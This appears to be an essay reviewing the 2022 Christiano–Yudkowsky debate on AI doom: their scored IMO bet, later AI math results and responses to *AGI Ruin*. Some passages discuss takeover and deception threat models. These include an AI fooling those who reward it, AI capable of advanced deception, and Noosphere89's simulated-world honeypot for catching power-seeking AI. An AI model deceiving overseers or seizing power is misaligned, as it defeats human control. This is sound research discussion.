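| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

An observer who initially trusted the two equally would favor Yudkowsky with about 67% confidence after a gold medal, or Christiano with about 52% confidence without one. The shifts differ in size because both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure to win it would have surprised neither of them.

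One commenter thought that even this was too much to conclude from a question neither man had studied carefully. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, little investment and little economic importance, so the result would be weak evidence about the main subject of the dispute, whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. Still, he said a win for Yudkowsky might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard (very fast) takeoff, which is a surprisingly large change given those limits.

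Yudkowsky explained in a comment how they had arrived at the bet. He had first named several things that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own: programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year, world output doubling within four years before the world ends, and $10 trillion spent on training a model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he did not expect many such programmers, or a $10 trillion model before people had already faced the alignment problem. So after months of talking, Yudkowsky was still attributing some predictions to Christiano that Christiano didn't make.

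Other people thought an AI gold medal was more likely than either of them did. A commenter thought most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and Christiano said he was uneasy that Yudkowsky's side was not the unusual one. Another commenter had just pushed a play-money prediction market on the question down from 58% to 40%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would lose about 1.3 bits to a forecaster at 40%, more than he would gain against Christiano. The bet could show which of the two had been less wrong, but not that Yudkowsky was an especially good forecaster of AI.

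### Five problems out of six

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold.

Christiano had worried beforehand about the wording of the deadline. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but the terms Christiano later wrote down required an AI built before the contest. On the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would judge the bet by an AI built before 15 July 2025 and working within the contest's time limits. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, and only complete solutions would count. If Yudkowsky claimed victory from an attempt later in the year, Christiano would not love it but would not think it crazy. He would have given that version about a 10% chance.

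The July results made most of this unnecessary. One commenter under the bet first thought the results might not meet its standards, and another thought they at least showed the technical capability. A later comment reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". The market's rules required an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, so Yudkowsky did not have to make a statement.

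Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and none did. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when a Google system, taking longer than the contest allows, solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. In 2025 both language models failed on problem 6. Yudkowsky had not bet against the 4%, so Christiano earned nothing from him. But this forecast was closer to what Christiano had meant than his forecast for gold. He had raised the latter to 8% because the problems might happen to be easy for a machine, and remained more confident that a machine would fail on the hardest ones.

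The 2025 problems were a lucky set for the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where the hardest problems are rated about 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, so Epoch AI saw the medal mainly as a gain in reliability. The models had one submission each and made no logical slips in five long proofs.

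This doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's bit, because Epoch AI was asking what the contest added to what people knew in the spring of 2025, and Christiano had given his 8% more than three years earlier. If AI had already reached this level before the contest, it had still progressed faster than he expected. Before the result, he had written on the market's page that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. The lucky problem set is a better reason to be cautious about the size of the update. Christiano had also said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

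### The Riemann hypothesis

The 2021 conversations also include a forecast about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested such a proof as an event that might fit his view of the future better than Christiano's. In the exchange recorded by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano gave a one-third chance that the proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about a 65% chance that it would come before the end of the world if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it was only about five years away.

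On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians checked it by computer the next day. The proof came before any sustained 7% growth, so the event to which Christiano had given a one-third probability happened.

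Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting different events and never agreed on a bet, so their numbers shouldn't be scored like the Olympiad bet. Scoring them that way would give Yudkowsky about a quarter of a bit if one third is compared with 40%, and nearly one bit if it is compared with 65%. The day after giving his number, Christiano also said that he didn't find an early proof very surprising, because he put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do.

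*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof surprised forecasters, whose estimate on the site Metaculus just beforehand was 2035. In 2021, though, Yudkowsky had been more doubtful that a proof would be a sign of danger. He said that the problem might prove unfairly easy for existing techniques while they were still far from AGI, and he suspected that an AI might solve it without being the kind that ends the world. He seems to have named it more firmly as a warning later, so he may have changed his mind, but a reader who looked only at the later statements would give him too much credit for what he said in 2021.

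### Disagreement 7 in 2026

The Riemann proof also prompted a new argument about whether AI will help much with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous (disagreement 7).

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that superhuman research has arrived before AI with broad autonomy in the real world, and he considers this order lucky. Claude worked for a long time on an extremely hard problem and, as far as anyone knows, did nothing alarming. Snider takes the proof as evidence that an AI can be clever enough to do alignment research without being too dangerous to trust, contrary to the usual objection to automating that research.

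A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is a solution for the AI to find. The proof is excellent news if robust alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but if alignment is far harder, or impossible, AI has become very good at research that makes AI more powerful and may still be far from solving alignment. Another commenter asked what "broad real-world autonomy" meant, since long independent research might already count. Any attempt to score Christiano's item has the same problem, because he and Yudkowsky never agreed on what would make a system catastrophically dangerous.

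The proof fits Christiano's expectation in one respect, since AI has done very hard research without first taking over the world. But the research was in mathematics, so it can't settle the item. Settling it would require measuring how much AI speeds up alignment research when it doubles the pace of AI research as a whole. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have agreed on such a measure in 2022, but it would probably have taken a while, given the trouble they had finding one question about a school mathematics contest.

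## Later reviews, citations and posts in the same form

### Votes and links

By April 2025, Christiano's reply had 898 karma and *AGI Ruin* had 929. They were the two highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2022; the third had 679. Karma doesn't show whether readers liked the arguments, the format or the author, or were just glad that somebody had answered Yudkowsky.

According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, published in February 2024, users wrote 5,330 posts in 2022, and 168 of them reached the final vote. Voters could rate a post good (1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9), or vote against it. *AGI Ruin* came first, Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post second and Christiano's reply third. Voters evidently still thought the argument over Yudkowsky's pessimism was among the site's most important topics of 2022.

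Voters in the Review were probably not rewarding Christiano's reply for its numbered-list format. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, goes through Yudkowsky's essay much more systematically than Christiano does, but it placed only 116th in the Review, despite ranking 15th among the year's posts by karma.

Christiano's reply had 27 pingbacks in an early tally. Pingbacks don't show why people linked to a post, and the same piece can count twice. Of the 26 links listed under the DeepMind post, for example, eight come from comments, five are second copies of posts published on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and one is the page of Review results.

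### Two reviews from January 2024

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, called the reply a clear reference point. He thought most people working on alignment had been closer to Christiano on the points where he and Yudkowsky disagreed, and mostly still were. He still showed the post to people who had read a little about the debate on social media and imagined one "safety" camp arguing with one camp of optimists. He also thought it showed that stating one's beliefs can be useful even without much justification.

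A list of bare claims can show a newcomer, as Kulveit intended, that informed people who take the danger seriously disagree about a lot, without establishing who is right.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wrote a longer and more critical review. She thought the reply touched on most of the key points but found it hard to follow in places, because Christiano answers Yudkowsky's claims without first restating them. She also thought many details were reactions to Yudkowsky's personal habits, which matter less to someone trying to understand the wider dispute.

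Kosoy regrouped the disagreements under three headings. Items 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, among others, depend on the speed of takeoff. Items 13–15, 17–20 and 24 depend on one's attitude to "prosaic alignment", or aligning AI built by roughly current methods. Items 8–14, 20, 22, 23 and 26 belong to the "metadebate" about what kinds of argument and evidence people should accept. Some items appear twice, but unlike Christiano's flat list, the grouping shows which opinions are likely to change together.

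Kosoy also offered her own model of takeoff. Christiano had earlier described AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that grows smoothly but reaches infinity at a finite date. It solves the equation dx/dt = x², in which the growth rate equals the square of the current level. He had also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, so the overall level doesn't jump when the new technology overtakes the old.

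Kosoy accepted both ideas and combined them, suggesting one hyperbola for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and another for AI designed to improve itself. The second curve can be much steeper than the first where they cross. If the first would reach infinity ten years after the crossing, a second curve with four times the slope at that point would get there in two and a half. So progress could be continuous, as Christiano expects, and still speed up sharply at the point where he says in item 4 that there is no crucial threshold. The model doesn't show that such a second curve exists. For that, Kosoy relied on her other theoretical work.

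One commenter thought the takeoff heading combined two questions. The commenter expected gradual progress until AI could do research on its own, then possibly a jump to superintelligence within months, and had largely unrelated reasons for the two expectations. Christiano had kept these questions somewhat separate, in items 4 and 10, so regrouping his list also lost some detail.

Kosoy sympathised with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but she thought he had failed to answer an important argument about uncertainty. Yudkowsky argued that if a rocket's designers forget something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to become more efficient. Similarly, a good future is a narrow target, so not understanding AI should make people more worried. This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty of doom that Christiano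 had objected to.

She also felt the reply lacked a statement that civilisation's current course with AI is not remotely sane. Christiano comes fairly close to this in his agreements, where he says that humanity may respond to the danger in a totally unproductive way and that he would not count on it to rise to the challenge.

Kosoy called people on Christiano's side "Prosers" and people on Yudkowsky's side "Poets", and said Poets want to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Yudkowsky objected to both the name and the description, writing that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either. His message to humanity, he wrote, is to "back off and augment", meaning that people should become more intelligent before trying again. Kosoy's review had called him a typical Poet, but that phrase is now crossed out, with a note about the difference. When somebody asked how augmented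 people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky said that any group still needing his hints should "wait and augment harder". Another reader found this answer coy.

### How later writers used the reply

Some people cite Christiano's reply as a summary of a camp's views or of their own. *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a good articulation of my feelings on this". In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Alex Lawsen (2022) recommended it to readers who wanted reactions from people who knew the field better than he did.

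Others cite Christiano's post for a single claim. Two members of the DeepMind team mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, but called it misleading and added "see Paul's Disagreement #1". Another reply cites disagreement 24 against Yudkowsky's claim that several AIs would act as one. Because Christiano numbered his disagreements, readers can refer to a whole argument in a few words.

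There is less evidence that people took the reply as a model for how to disagree. Kulveit recommended this general type of post, but the later writers discussed below credit other models or give other reasons for writing.

By 2026 people were also judging Yudkowsky's forecasts against Christiano's. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by the LessWrong user lc, led to an argument about whether Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the path of AI precisely. One commenter said that the group was "basically just Paul", and that Christiano was ahead but not by a huge margin. The commenter mentioned the lost Olympiad bet and reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff by his own definition. This report is second-hand, but if accurate it would be a big concession on a subject that many of his 27 items address.

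### Other point-by-point answers to Yudkowsky

Lawsen's post and the DeepMind survey came out within two months of Christiano's reply. In March 2023, Quintin Pope published his objections to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Noosphere89 responded to Yudkowsky's original essay in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (2024).

| Post | Model or occasion | Agreements | Yudkowsky's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
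| DeepMind survey | The team's own discussions | Yes, as ratings | Summarised in a sentence or two |
| Lawsen | The DeepMind survey | Yes, often just "Yep" | Given in DeepMind's summaries |
| Pope | Complaints that optimists ignored Yudkowsky's specific arguments | No separate list | Described or quoted in each segment |
| Noosphere89 | An earlier comment by the same user | No separate list | Quoted, usually in full |

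If we count only writers who credit their model as imitators, Lawsen imitated DeepMind and none of these writers imitated Christiano. All four tell the reader which claim they are answering, as Kosoy wanted.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team answered the survey anonymously. They mostly agreed that AI is not limited to human ability, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. They mostly rejected the need for a "pivotal act" and the claim that a world that was going to survive would already have a plan. They were split on whether countries could cooperate to avoid building AGI and whether narrow AI could help them do so.

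The survey also lists cruxes, which Christiano's reply does not. One, a more specific version of his item 7, is whether AI will become useful for alignment work before it becomes capable of advanced deception.

The team found that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. Its single scale from "agree" to "disagree" mixed the two, so many of these answers came out as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team wrote in the survey that two separate scores would have been better. Christiano's 19 agreements have the same problem, because a reader can see that he accepts a claim but not how much it adds to his estimate of the risk.

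The researcher who ran the survey later reviewed it and was glad to have done it. By then, the team was working on basically everything it had listed as a possible implication for its research. So far, AI's usefulness for alignment seemed slightly ahead of its ability to deceive. The researcher had hoped other groups would run the survey too. A few people asked for the template, but no other group seems to have used it.

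Lawsen also offered a blank template, hoping to encourage others to write down their reactions. He was not an alignment researcher, and he tried to record what he thought before adjusting for the opinions of the field. He wrote his responses about as quickly as he would write tweets. He answered points 1 to 36 but skipped the section on civilisation's failings because he didn't expect responding to it to be productive.

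Lawsen agreed with a lot of the list. He was often more than 50% convinced of a point but well short of certain, and said that the further reasons people gave him didn't make him more confident. His sharpest objection was to point 26, which says that knowing a system plans to kill people doesn't let anyone build a stronger system without such a plan. Lawsen thought that proof of such a plan might persuade people to stop developing more capable AI, which he otherwise considered a ridiculous hope. His post got no comments.

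Pope had said in 2022 that he wasn't writing a list because he rejected Yudkowsky's whole framing. His 2023 post goes through the interview claim by claim anyway, but at enough length to set out his own framing. Yudkowsky had used ice cream to show how training can go wrong, since evolution shaped people to want foods like honey and meat and they ended up wanting something that didn't exist at the time. Pope replied that evolution gave people reward circuits that respond to sugar, salt and fat, and that eating ice cream activates those circuits, which makes a person more inclined to eat it again. The lesson he drew for developers was not to reward an AI for bad actions.

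He admitted that this isn't easy, since developers often train with learned reward functions they don't fully understand. It also doesn't help much when an AI fools the people giving the rewards, the problem Yudkowsky raises in point 18. Still, Christiano covers the comparison with evolution in one short item, and Pope's version gives a critic far more to respond to. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%.

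Noosphere89 answered 18 of Yudkowsky's 43 points and rejected one that Christiano had accepted, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Noosphere89 argued that because developers control the data an AI learns from, they could train it in a simulated world slightly different from the real one and deliberately give it chances to seize power there. An AI that tried to do so would reveal itself before it could do any damage. The plan depends on the AI being unable to tell the simulation from reality, which Noosphere89 treated as nearly certain.

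The post concludes that the field has already met Yudkowsky's standard of an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. That claim is about as confident as those in *AGI Ruin*, but optimistic. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum received two comments: an automatic summary and Noosphere89's correction of it.

### Earlier written accounts

Long before 2022, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, listed 18 numbered intuitions behind the dispute between Christiano and MIRI. Both sides shared four, such as the view that a highly intelligent agent could have a silly goal. Six motivated MIRI's theoretical work, and eight motivated Christiano's attempts to align systems built by ordinary machine learning. She expected people to agree more easily on how compelling an intuition was than on which research to do.

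Taylor talked to Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others, and checked MIRI's six with Nate Soares. Christiano's reply is full of guesses about what Yudkowsky thinks, some of which this kind of checking would have removed. Her list also showed that the two sides were converging on the question of how simple rules of reasoning can carry over to problems where nobody can check the answer quickly. Wei Dai, a third party and longtime contributor to these debates, used the post to explain that he was more pessimistic than both sides on two separate issues.

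Open Philanthropy gave reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from AI a set form to fill in. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one of the completed forms. The instructions allowed short answers and said that Carlsmith would normally see them, so that he could improve the next version. Giving every reviewer the same questions makes the answers easy to compare, but lets whoever writes the questions decide what the disagreement is about.

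### Lists in 2025

The recent piece most similar to Christiano's list of agreements is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly transforms the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity or the internet.

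The two sides had already argued in public. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six numbered theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground was hard to find and said that people committed to one worldview have difficulty understanding another.

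The joint statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where some participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The statement lists eleven numbered agreements, most with a note of where the two sides still differ, and doesn't mention Christiano.

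This method avoids the main weakness of Christiano's list, because each side describes its own position. But some of the agreement is conditional. Both sides say that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that things would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They disagree mainly about whether it will arrive that soon. A commenter asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's mind.

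Opponents can also agree on a forecast and be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Williams reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that makes this look doubtful, although Claude found it together with a mathematician.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave critics a new text to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, and said the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case for doom. A point-by-point disagreement needs a text like that, and *AGI Ruin* had served the purpose in 2022, although Yudkowsky thought it was poorly organized.

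Some of the book's defenders wanted critics to say where they agreed. In the discussion of *The title is reasonable* on LessWrong, one person wrote that everyone seemed to think the status quo was insane, and told critics "Don't forget to say that part too." Christiano had put his agreements first for much the same reason. Another participant answered the commenter that he basically complains when he sees opinions that seem importantly wrong. Max Harms of MIRI, defending the book against a critical review, acknowledged agreement in the title of his reply, which said that the reviewer "gets the most important part right".

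The exchange over the philosopher William MacAskill's review shows why it matters to restate an opponent's view correctly. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described him as optimistic that whoever builds superintelligence will use it wisely. MacAskill quoted the sentence in a comment and answered "Definitely disagree!", because he expects people to make a mess of the future even if alignment goes well. He gave the same answer to the claim that he wanted humanity to put all its eggs in one basket. He could correct both mistakes quickly because the reply had stated them plainly.

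Other people have tried to show how the items on a list fit together. For a live debate, Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI doom, listed eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon. He argued that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. His opponent didn't agree with everything but appreciated the effort to make the debate easier to follow. A sceptic can defend one item on Shapira's list and ignore the other ten. Readers of Christiano's 27 disagreements, by contrast, have to guess which ones his optimism depends on.

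*Why They Disagree* (2025) labels each point of difference by type and marks whether it is a root of the dispute. One example compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio on AI and jobs. Both say that AI will eliminate jobs, but they differ on whether the gains will be widely shared, whether the labour market will correct itself, and whether the whole transition is desirable. The paper classes the first two differences as causal and the third as evaluative, so a reader can see that evidence about wages might settle only part of the argument. However, it marks all three as roots, so the reader still can't tell where to start.
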